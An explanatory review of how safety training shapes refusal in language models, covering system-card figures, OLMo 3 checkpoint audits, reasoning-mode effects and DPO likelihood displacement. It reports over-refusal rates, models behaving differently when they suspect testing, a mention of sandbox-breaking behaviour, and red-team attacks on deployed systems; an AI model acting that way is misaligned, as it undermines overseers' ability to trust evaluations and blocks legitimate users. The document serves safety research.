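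So Anthropic could say with some confidence where the model failed, but not why. Mythos Preview may have missed the harm, or recognised it and complied. It may have treated the questions as coming from people who would take the drug regardless and would be safer if well informed. Or training may have included few examples about drugs. More examples would help with missing coverage, but a disagreement about when to give safety advice to drug users needs a clearer policy first.

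The problem also continued after it was discovered. Anthropic said it had added the category to drive and measure improvement, including in models for general release. In July, it again named illegal substances, along with disordered eating, as the main reason Opus 5 scored slightly below other recent models. The answers sometimes gave more practical detail than harm reduction justified. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reported a harmless response rate that was slightly lower still, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

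That is decent evidence for the symptom critique, but Anthropic may have accepted some failures on drug questions to avoid refusing people who need safety information. The cards don't show which explanation is correct.

### Harder requests and longer conversations

By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 99.78% on the ordinary test, which left almost no room to measure further improvement. Anthropic added harder, experimental tests in its system card for Opus 4.6 and ran them again on Mythos Preview, with 1,000 English-only prompts per category.

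These tests were nearly saturated from the start. Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 99.14% of the harder requests, Opus 4.6 to 99.19% and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.27%, with margins of error of about 0.1 points. Over-refusal was between 0.02% and 0.16%. All three models did better on the harder requests than on the ordinary ones in English, where they scored between 97.64% and 98.37%. For these models, a request's topic seems to have mattered more than its intended difficulty.

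Longer conversations are more revealing. Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a simulated user, with a persona, objectives and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user over many turns. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran these tests on Opus 5 with the production classifiers off:

| Topic | Single requests, API | Conversations, API | Conversations, claude.ai |
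|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Child safety | 100% | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |

A conversation can fail without the model giving harmful help. On suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's reviewers criticised Opus 5 for long, circuitous replies to people in distress, for speculating about diagnoses, and for suggesting harm-reduction methods that clinicians dispute. A judge looking only for dangerous instructions might have passed some of those replies. Even so, a model can look nearly perfect on single requests and still handle a sizeable share of longer conversations badly.

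The conversation scores are also noisy. Mythos Preview scored 94% on suicide and self-harm in April, and Mythos 5 scored 54% in July. Anthropic revises these evaluations between cards, so it is hard to say how much of that drop came from the model.

Opus 5's remaining failures clustered in requests that looked innocent, such as ones framed as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. The model was more willing in those settings to produce content it might have declined if the user's intent had been clearer. A transcript alone can't show whether the model missed the harm, or saw it but gave the fictional frame more weight.

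Single-turn refusal rankings can also be a poor guide to how models behave as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Anthropic gave models malicious tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, using that product's system prompt. Mythos Preview, the weakest of the three on ordinary harmful requests, refused 96.72% of the malicious tasks, compared with 83.31% for Opus 4.6 and 80.94% for Sonnet 4.6. Despite their near-perfect refusal scores in chat, the two older models had not consistently refused a new group of tasks that involved creating ransomware.

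Agents show the same trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports that in Claude Code's cyber tests, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, of the models tested, helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious ones least often. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

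### Reasoning over written rules

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, has published more about two of its training methods. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes a method for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The method teaches a model the text of the safety rules directly, whereas ordinary safety training leaves the model to infer the rules from examples of good and bad answers.

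OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful and puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the prompt. The model reasons about which rules apply and then answers. A judge model, also given the policy, keeps only the good examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so the model has to recall the rules. Then, in a round of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the policy. OpenAI hides the chain of thought from the judge at this stage, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to write reasoning that only looks good.

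OpenAI used the method on its o-series of reasoning models. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), the company compared the first of them, o1-preview, with GPT-4o, an earlier model that does not reason at length before answering:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, standard harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Safe answers, jailbreaks and edge cases | 71.4% | 93.4% |
| Answers given to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (XSTest) | 92.4% | 97.6% |

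Scores on the standard test could rise by at most one point, so it could show little benefit. On the difficult requests, unsafe answers fell from 28.6% to 6.6%. o1-preview also refused fewer harmless requests, whereas a model that had only become more cautious would have refused more. OpenAI did not say whether separate classifiers were on during the tests.

This comparison makes deliberative alignment look promising but doesn't isolate its effect, because OpenAI also trained o1-preview to reason about mathematics and code. A model that thinks for longer may spot more disguised requests without having learned any safety policy. A model that states a rule correctly also won't necessarily follow it, since some reasoning models recognise harm in their chain of thought and answer anyway.

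### Rewarding safe content instead of refusal

Training a model to choose between full help and refusal works poorly for dual-use questions, where the same information could serve a researcher or an attacker. The model has to infer the user's intention from a few lines of text, and a wrong inference means either fully helping an attacker or refusing someone with a good reason to ask.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes training that judges the content of the answer instead. The reward is roughly a product,

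$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. An invented example shows the effect. A detailed answer that gives dangerous instructions might get $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but not much use, so it might get $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. An answer that explains the general principles, leaves out the dangerous steps and points to a legitimate route might get $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$. Training therefore favours the most useful answer that stays safe.

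Multiplication applies the safety score to each answer separately, so safe answers can't pay for a harmful one as they could in Safe RLHF.

OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-5 and reported that it made models safer, especially on dual-use requests, and substantially more helpful. The remaining failures were also less severe. OpenAI compared released products and also ran controlled experiments that changed the safety training. These experiments are much better evidence about the method than a comparison between two generations of model.

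Safe completion also makes refusal rates harder to interpret, because a good answer may help with part of a request without containing a phrase that a search would count as a refusal. The wording of a refusal also matters. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tended to discuss why a request was a problem, which its reviewers generally welcomed. But when the model declined to help coordinate fake social media posts, it sometimes explained so much that the user could have learned what platforms look for when detecting such posts.

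### Why no single method gets the credit

The published descriptions of training are incomplete. Anthropic says Opus 5 underwent "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining, aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a document describing how the company wants the model to behave. It adds that crowdworkers contribute preference choices, safety evaluations and adversarial tests. That suggests some form of preference training but doesn't show how much it contributed. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

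To measure the effect of each training stage, outsiders would need scores from checkpoints saved between stages, which can be obtained for the open model OLMo 3. Anthropic comes closest to this when it tests a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has reduced harmlessness training. In a simulated social media environment, the helpful-only Mythos Preview completed 59.5% of the success criteria for a voter suppression campaign and 42.1% for a campaign to inflame social divisions. Anthropic reports that the fully trained model completed almost none because it generally refused from the start.

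That is strong evidence that the harmlessness training as a whole changed behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from supervised examples, preference optimisation or other parts of the training. It also doesn't show whether the released model kept the underlying ability to give harmful answers, although the Arditi group's experiments on open models make that likely.

The developers also write the tests and choose the judges. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and Anthropic publishes results unflattering to its newest models, but outsiders can't check unpublished prompts. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *GPT 5.5*, his review of OpenAI's card for that model, that the company doesn't describe exactly what one of its tests measures. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting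 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Some of the protection that users meet comes from classifiers that are separate from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

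Anthropic released the previous generation in the same two forms, and with the classifiers off, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 96.94% and 97.09% in the July table. The refusal test therefore did not measure most of the difference between the two products. It also understates needless refusals for some users. Fable 5's over-refusal rate was 0.01%, but Help Net Security reports that the classifiers on the current Fable block most biology research tasks, which a biologist with a legitimate project would experience as over-refusal.

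The classifiers can change while the model's own refusal training stays the same. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

When those safeguards are on, attack tests measure the whole system. Outside testers tried to complete a set of harmful cybersecurity tasks with Opus 5. Trajectory Labs completed one task in roughly 100 hours, using an approach that Anthropic does not expect to carry over easily to others. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker failed on every task, with 150 attempts at each. These results are a good reason to trust the deployed system more on these tasks, but they can't show how much of the resistance came from the model's training, because a classifier could have blocked an answer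 that the model would otherwise have given.

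## OLMo 3: unsafe answers after each training stage

The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data and code for its OLMo 3 models, along with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each training stage. Anyone can put the same harmful queries to every checkpoint and see after which stages the answers change. The makers of Claude and GPT don't let outsiders test their models after each stage.

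In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The base model, which had only been pretrained, gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench. The Instruct version's rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end of its training. Nearly all the improvement therefore happened before preference optimisation began.

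### How the checkpoints relate

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main branches of models. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both branches go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, in which much of the reward comes from automatic checks such as whether a maths answer is correct.

Only 4% of the prompts in the Think SFT data (about 90,000 of 2.27 million) come from safety datasets. The share is 5% in the Instruct SFT data and 10% in the Instruct DPO data.

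The OLMo team started Instruct training from the Think SFT checkpoint after finding that this improved Instruct models. The Instruct model therefore had two rounds of supervised safety examples, while the Think model had one. The extra round alone could make Instruct safer, regardless of how reasoning affects safety.

### The audit's figures

Latif's group at Cognizant AI Lab gave each checkpoint 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Each checkpoint answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the final answer safe or unsafe. The last column gives the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the checkpoint fulfilled, according to the benchmark's own judge, a small model trained for this task.

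| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, on both sets of requests. The second judge classed far more answers as compliant than the first did, but its rate also rose at the DPO stage, so a quirk of the Claude judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

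With one answer per request, the smaller differences are weak evidence. On SORRY-Bench, the three Instruct rates correspond to about 13, 23 and 17 unsafe answers, and the gap of four between the SFT checkpoint and the final model could easily be chance. On AILuminate, which is larger, the count rose from about 58 to about 107 at the DPO stage, which is unlikely to be chance. It then rose to about 118, an increase small enough that it could be chance.

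The starting figure of 39.0% was measured differently from the later ones. The base model isn't a chatbot, so the auditors gave it requests as raw text to continue, but gave them to the later checkpoints in a chat format. Part of the fall after SFT may come from the change in format, though probably not much of it.

The other five checkpoints come from RL-Zero, a side experiment in which the OLMo team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench depended heavily on the training task. It was 55.7% after training on general chat, well above the base model's rate, 35.1% after training on maths, and 10.3% after training on precise instruction following (obeying checkable constraints, such as format rules).

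That last figure is odd, since none of these tasks was about safety. The model may have learned to satisfy the constraint and neglect the content. It would then give little harmful help without having learned to refuse, but the unsafe rate alone can't show whether this happened.

### The OLMo team's own tables

Ettinger and colleagues also scored each stage. Their safety figure is an average over six benchmarks, and higher is better.

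| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

The two sources agree that Instruct is safer than Think, that the final Instruct model is slightly less safe than its SFT checkpoint, and that reinforcement learning made the Think model safer than it was after DPO. Tülu 3, the institute's earlier open recipe, also lost a little safety in its last stage. OLMo 3 reused safety prompts and tests from Tülu 3, so Tülu 3 is more a related case than an independent one.

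They disagree about DPO. In the team's averages for the 7B models, it raised safety slightly in both branches.

For Instruct, the way the team calculates the average explains part of the conflict. It gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, and these moved in opposite directions:

| Instruct 7B | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, HarmBench (mostly plain harmful requests) | 87.7% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
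| Refusals, one well-known family of disguises | 90.0% | 82.9% | 75.2% |
| Refusals, harmful requests in WildJailbreak (disguised) | 80.9% | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| Answers given, harmless requests in WildJailbreak | 88.1% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

Over-refusal on the WildJailbreak set fell from 11.9% to 2.0%, which users would welcome, but the model also refused fewer harmful requests when they were disguised. The trade-off was much starker in the 32B Instruct model, where DPO cut over-refusal on that set from 13.1% to 0.4% but also cut refusals of disguised harmful requests from 83.5% to 51.5%. The average score fell only from 92.1 to 88.9, so a change that large is hard to see from the average alone.

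This doesn't explain everything. At the DPO stage, unsafe answers from the 7B Instruct model fell by more than half on HarmBench but nearly doubled on the audit's requests, even though neither set of requests was disguised. The conflict is clearer for the Think model, because its results on all the team's tests of harmful requests improved or stayed about level under DPO.

The choice of requests is a likely reason. AILuminate covers hazards that HarmBench's categories don't name, such as specialised advice and sexual content, and a model can become safer on hacking while becoming less safe on medical questions. The judges also differed. The team used WildGuard, an open classifier, for most of its tests, and on several tests the team counted refusals, whereas the audit counted harmful help.

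How answers were generated may also matter, particularly for Think. Latif's group always took the most probable next token. The OLMo team sampled with some randomness and averaged three runs, having found that its thinking models "degenerate quickly" with little randomness. If Think degenerated in the audit, its figures partly reflect the decoding method.

DPO raised the unsafe rate on the audit's requests under the audit's conditions, but this doesn't show that the model became less safe in general.

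### A possible cause in the preference data

The OLMo team gave safety prompts a larger share of the DPO mix than of the SFT mix, but refusals of disguised requests still fell after DPO. The way the team built its DPO comparisons may help explain the drop.

For many pairs, the team took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller relative, Qwen3-0.6B. They assumed the large model's answer would be better, without judging each pair. This works well for maths, but on a harmful query the label only shows which model wrote the answer, not which answer was safer.

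Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers for DPO with thinking off. In the OLMo team's own tests with that setting, it refused only 25.7% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak. Some of the DPO prompts came from WildJailbreak's training set, so many of the preferred answers to disguised harmful requests probably complied with them, unless the team filtered such pairs out.

This explanation fits the large fall on WildJailbreak but not the improvement on HarmBench after DPO. Qwen3-32B gave safe answers to 77.3% of HarmBench requests, a smaller share than OLMo's SFT checkpoints did. The team also used pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, which may have pushed OLMo towards safer answers. Razin's group found in other models that DPO can make refusals less likely even when the preferred answers are refusals, but neither study of OLMo 3 tested for that.

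### The same weights with thinking switched on

Think and Instruct differ in too many ways for a comparison of their scores to show how reasoning affects safety. Latif and colleagues therefore tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with thinking on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain a difference in the results.

| Qwen3 size | Unsafe, thinking off | Unsafe, thinking on |
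|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The rate rose at all four sizes. The rise for the largest model is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0535), so on these figures alone the effect might disappear in bigger models. But the increases were larger with two other judges. Llama Guard 2 flagged 3.6% of the 8B model's answers with thinking off and 9.1% with it on, and SORRY-Bench's judge counted 37.1% of the benchmark's requests as fulfilled with thinking off and 58.6% with it on.

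Those figures cover only the final answer. An open model also shows the user its reasoning, which can contain harmful help even when the answer is a refusal. When Latif's group counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was unsafe, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points, a statistically significant increase at every model size.

The Qwen3 result is compatible with o1-preview's better safety scores, because OpenAI had trained that model to reason about safety rules. But it does rule out the idea that more reasoning makes every model safer. It also shows that a model's refusal rate depends on the mode it runs in, so a developer who tests only one mode may miss a large share of the failures.

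Latif and colleagues then proposed a fix called ESPG. At each step, the method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers for safety and helpfulness, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well. A penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values. During training the model also receives written safety instructions, which the researchers remove for the test.

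Training VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with this method on only 30 prompts, half of them harmless, cut the unsafe rate for whole responses from 15.4% to 9.9%. Accuracy on 200 maths problems fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the penalty on changing the weights, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%.

The researchers were testing their own proposal, and the evidence is preliminary. The same Claude model supplied the training scores and judged the final test, so ESPG may partly have learned to produce answers that this particular model scores highly. They trained one model once, had already tried earlier versions on the same test prompts, and didn't run a proper test of over-refusal. They acknowledge all of this. They also compared ESPG with a standard reinforcement learning method, which had almost no effect (15.2%), but it used different training prompts and a different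 budget, so the comparison is weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

### How far refusal depends on earlier training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that two checkpoints can refuse equally often and still react very differently to the next stage of training. Every comparison so far treats a checkpoint's score as a fair summary of its state, and so could miss such differences.

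The experiment used six copies of an early OLMo 2 checkpoint with 1 billion parameters, which had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. Each copy was then trained on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the earlier amount, of a different kind of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO on general preference data that wasn't aimed at safety.

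After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. After DPO, both copies refused much less often, and the web copy's refusal rate fell more. The table shows the drops in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Harmful requests from | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
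| XSTest, unsafe half | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

After DPO on data chosen to make a model more helpful, the safety copy lost about 27% of its refusals and the web copy lost about 36%. Losses this large make a rise in unsafe answers at OLMo 3's DPO stage less surprising, although OLMo 3 is larger and its preference data did include safety prompts.

The timing of the safety text mattered. Lu's group trained two further copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. On AdvBench, DPO reduced refusal by 2.6 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the copy trained on it first. The web copy also lost more refusal than the safety copy (16.9 points against 6.1) when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors, a task unrelated to safety. Both copies learned the arithmetic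 equally well. The main result also held in a second model family, Pythia.

However, the safety copy also refused harmless requests more often. A classifier that measured harm in the answers, rather than refusal, found at most a weak difference between the two copies, so the effect that lasted was a general readiness to refuse.

The effect was also smaller when the researchers inserted the same 500 million tokens later in pretraining. After 504 billion tokens, the average advantage fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, with a lot of variation between runs, and after 4 trillion it was about half a point. The inserted text's share of pretraining seems to matter more than its amount, since inserting far fewer tokens at the early checkpoint also did almost nothing. OLMo 3's last stage of pretraining, on long documents, used 50 billion tokens after roughly 6 trillion. That is about 0.8%, within the range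 where Lu's group saw an effect, so the choice of final text could matter in a full-sized model, though nobody has shown that it does.

This is some of the better evidence the symptom critique has that behaviour can hide a difference that matters later. The refusal rate after SFT didn't indicate which copy would keep its refusals. But Lu and colleagues couldn't find the difference inside the models either. DPO changed the weights of both copies by almost the same amount, and a probe based on the refusal direction didn't clearly separate them. The researchers discovered the problem by the engineers' method of training the models further and measuring again.

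### What the stage records leave open

The data and the training objective both change from one OLMo 3 checkpoint to the next. Between SFT and DPO on the Instruct branch, the team switched from training on example answers to training on comparisons between answers, cut the number of prompts from 2.15 million to 260,000, used answers from different models, and filtered some of the pairs to discourage long replies. Any of these changes could have raised the unsafe rate, so comparing the checkpoints shows when the rate rose but not which change caused it.

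After releasing the 32B Think model, the OLMo team continued its reinforcement learning on the same dataset, from 750 steps to 2,300. The safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Refusals of disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, while over-refusal rose from 0.3% to 7.7%. This comparison comes closer to isolating a cause because the stage and the data were the same, which makes the extra training the obvious cause. The result suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how long it runs, but it is still unclear what the model learned from the additional steps.

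Because the data is public, researchers could separate the other causes by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could run SFT on only the preferred answers from the DPO set, which would keep the data and change the objective. The OLMo team has already trained versions of the Instruct model with the safety prompts removed from the DPO data, but the published results for these versions cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, code, instruction following and chat, not safety.

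## When DPO on refusals made a model refuse less

Several things changed at once in OLMo 3's DPO stage, so it is hard to tell why unsafe answers became more common. Razin and colleagues ran a much simpler experiment, using DPO to train two open chat models solely to refuse harmful queries. They included no helpfulness data that could have made the models refuse less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

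Those figures are for the prompts used in training. Refusal fell by similar amounts on prompts that the team had held back.

### How the team built the training pairs

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, which has 450 basic prompts. The team dropped 15 for lack of suitable human-labelled answers and trained on 85% of the rest, about 370. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and the benchmark's judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both or neither were refusals, a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred answer.

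These ties were the usual case, since both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, and Llama declined in a sentence both times and offered to help with something else. The preference label recorded only which wording the reward model scored higher, and after DPO the model wrote the email.

A developer who builds pairs this way will get more ties as the model gets safer. If a model refuses 99% of harmful queries, at least $0.99^2 \approx 98\%$ of its pairs should be two refusals.

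### How both answers can lose probability

The DPO loss can fall by the same amount whether the refusal gains probability or both answers lose it. In the earlier invented example, the loss fell even though the refusal became about 7 times less likely (its log-probability went from −22 to −24), because the compliant answer became about 400 times less likely (from −23 to −29).

Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. In their refusal experiment, that average fell by 48.1 for Llama and 59.2 for Gemma. For a 50-token refusal, a fall of 48.1 would make each token about 2.6 times less likely on average.

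The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when these answers lose probability, others must gain it. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as the same refusal in other words. Razin's group calls it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse answers.

A specific refusal with a log-probability of −22 started with a probability of only about 3 in 10 billion, so losing it alone would barely change the refusal rate. The rate falls when training makes refusals of all kinds less likely, including ones that weren't in the data.

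### Where the probability goes

*LeanPO* (2025), a paper on training models that interpret video, lists three of the causes researchers had already proposed for displacement: limited model capacity, conflicting updates from different training examples, and a poor starting point left by SFT. Razin's group looked for the simplest setting in which displacement still happens, and found that a single prompt with one-token answers was enough. The prompt asked whether the model would make a certain statement. In one version, the preferred answer was "No" and the rejected one was "Never".

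Training OLMo-1B, an early model from the Allen Institute, to prefer one way of disagreeing over another made "Yes" much more likely. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 40 percentage points, and "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight runs that the team counted as stable.

The reversal didn't last. By step 25, the words gaining the most probability were variants of "no", such as the same word with a space before it. The reversal was also far from universal. In Gemma-2B, a word of agreement was among the biggest gainers in at most three of ten runs. Without the short round of SFT that normally came first, "Yes" was among them in seven of ten runs for Gemma-2B, but in none for OLMo-1B. When the team trained models to prefer "Yes" to "No", most of the probability went to variants of "yes", a harmless shift.

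Training on two similar answers can make the opposite answer more likely, but it doesn't always, and the effect can be temporary. The refusal experiment lasted only about a dozen updates, so it doesn't show whether the models would have started refusing again with more training.

The explanation lies in how a model chooses its next token. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, $W_z$. The token's score is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to be chosen.

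To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. This changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}\rangle.$$

If each token had just two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis, the difference between "No" and "Never" would be, say, $(0.5, -1)$ (these values are invented).

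| Token | Agreement, emphasis | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Never | (−1.5, 1) | −1.75 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 |

The logit of "No" rises by 1.25 relative to "Never", as the developer wanted, but falls by 1 relative to "Yes". This makes "Yes" about 2.7 times as likely relative to "No" as it was before. "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards agreement.

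Training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which pushes "No" back up. Razin and colleagues proved that, in this one-token setting, the preferred answer could never lose probability if training left $h$ unchanged. In real models, they found that the difference vector often points in a direction largely unrelated to the preferred token. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the difference had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it, so most of the push on $h$ was unrelated to "No".

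### Scoring how similar two answers are

With longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. The team's theory predicts that the preferred answer loses more probability when its embeddings resemble those of the rejected answer, because pushing one down then drags the other down with it. To measure this, they defined the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $h^w_t$ for the embedding from which the model predicts token $t$ of the preferred answer, and $h^l_t$ for the same thing in the rejected answer. Then

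$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_t h^w_t,\; \sum_t h^l_t \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_t h^w_t \Big\|^2.$$

The score is the inner product of the preferred and rejected answers' summed embeddings, minus the preferred sum's inner product with itself. If the preferred sum is $(3, 1)$, a rejected answer with the sum $(4, 1)$ gives a score of $13 - 10 = 3$, while one with the sum $(1, 3)$ gives $6 - 10 = -4$. The theory predicts more displacement for the pair that scores 3.

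The score considerably simplifies the theory by replacing every weight with 1. In the exact formula, each pair of positions has its own weight between −2 and 2, and the team found that over 69% of these weights were positive on average. The theory itself treats the hidden embeddings as numbers that training can adjust directly, and it describes only the next instant of training.

Even so, the score predicted displacement very well. Razin's group took pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained models on 512-pair subsets that differed in CHES score. The higher a subset's scores, the more log-probability its preferred answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring subsets the preferred answers gained log-probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses, although earlier work had suggested that it would.

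The raw score also tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer than the preferred one. The team corrected for this before using the score to filter the refusal data. They divided the inner product by the product of the two answers' lengths, and the squared term by the square of the preferred answer's length.

### Filtering the pairs, or adding imitation

In the refusal data, pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher corrected scores than pairs with one of each. When Razin's group kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of the pairs, about 18 of them, DPO raised refusal instead of reducing it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results. With more than 15%, refusal fell again.

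They compared this with a remedy that other researchers had proposed, which adds an imitation term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

The added imitation term grows whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely, so it penalises the model for lowering the loss by making both answers less likely. Adding the term also prevented the fall in refusal, but filtering raised refusal more. The comparison was reasonably fair to the imitation term, because the team chose the weight $\lambda$ that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. ORPO has a built-in imitation term, which may have helped it reach low attack success rates in other experiments. Razin's group left open whether ORPO suffers from displacement.

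A third set of pairs came from SORRY-Bench, in which humans labelled answers from a range of models. Each pair contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer, and DPO on these pairs did not reduce refusal either.

The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred answers:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
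| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Surprisingly, filtering the pairs raised refusal more than the imitation term did, even though the preferred answers still lost a great deal of probability. A developer who watched only the log-probabilities would have rejected the better of the two fixes. Most likely, other refusals gained the probability that the preferred answers lost. Displacement alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse in refusal, since it also happened in the runs where refusal improved. Where the lost probability goes matters more, and the CHES score doesn't measure that directly.

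Other differences between the runs could have contributed. With the team's batch size of 32, one pass through 18 pairs is a single update, compared with about a dozen for the full set. Less training could explain why refusal didn't fall, but not why it rose. A run on 18 randomly chosen pairs would have been a useful control. For the human-labelled pairs, the team used a learning rate one fifth as high, so those models may have changed less for that reason alone.

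The best evidence that similar answers caused the drop in refusals comes from two further runs. The team trained only on pairs of two refusals in one run and only on pairs of two compliant answers in the other. Refusals fell in both runs by about as much as they had with the full dataset. The team also replaced DPO with IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, and saw the same kind of drop.

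### What later work adds

Displacement is well established. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probability of both answers towards zero. The evidence for the collapse in refusal is much narrower and comes mainly from the two models in Razin's experiment.

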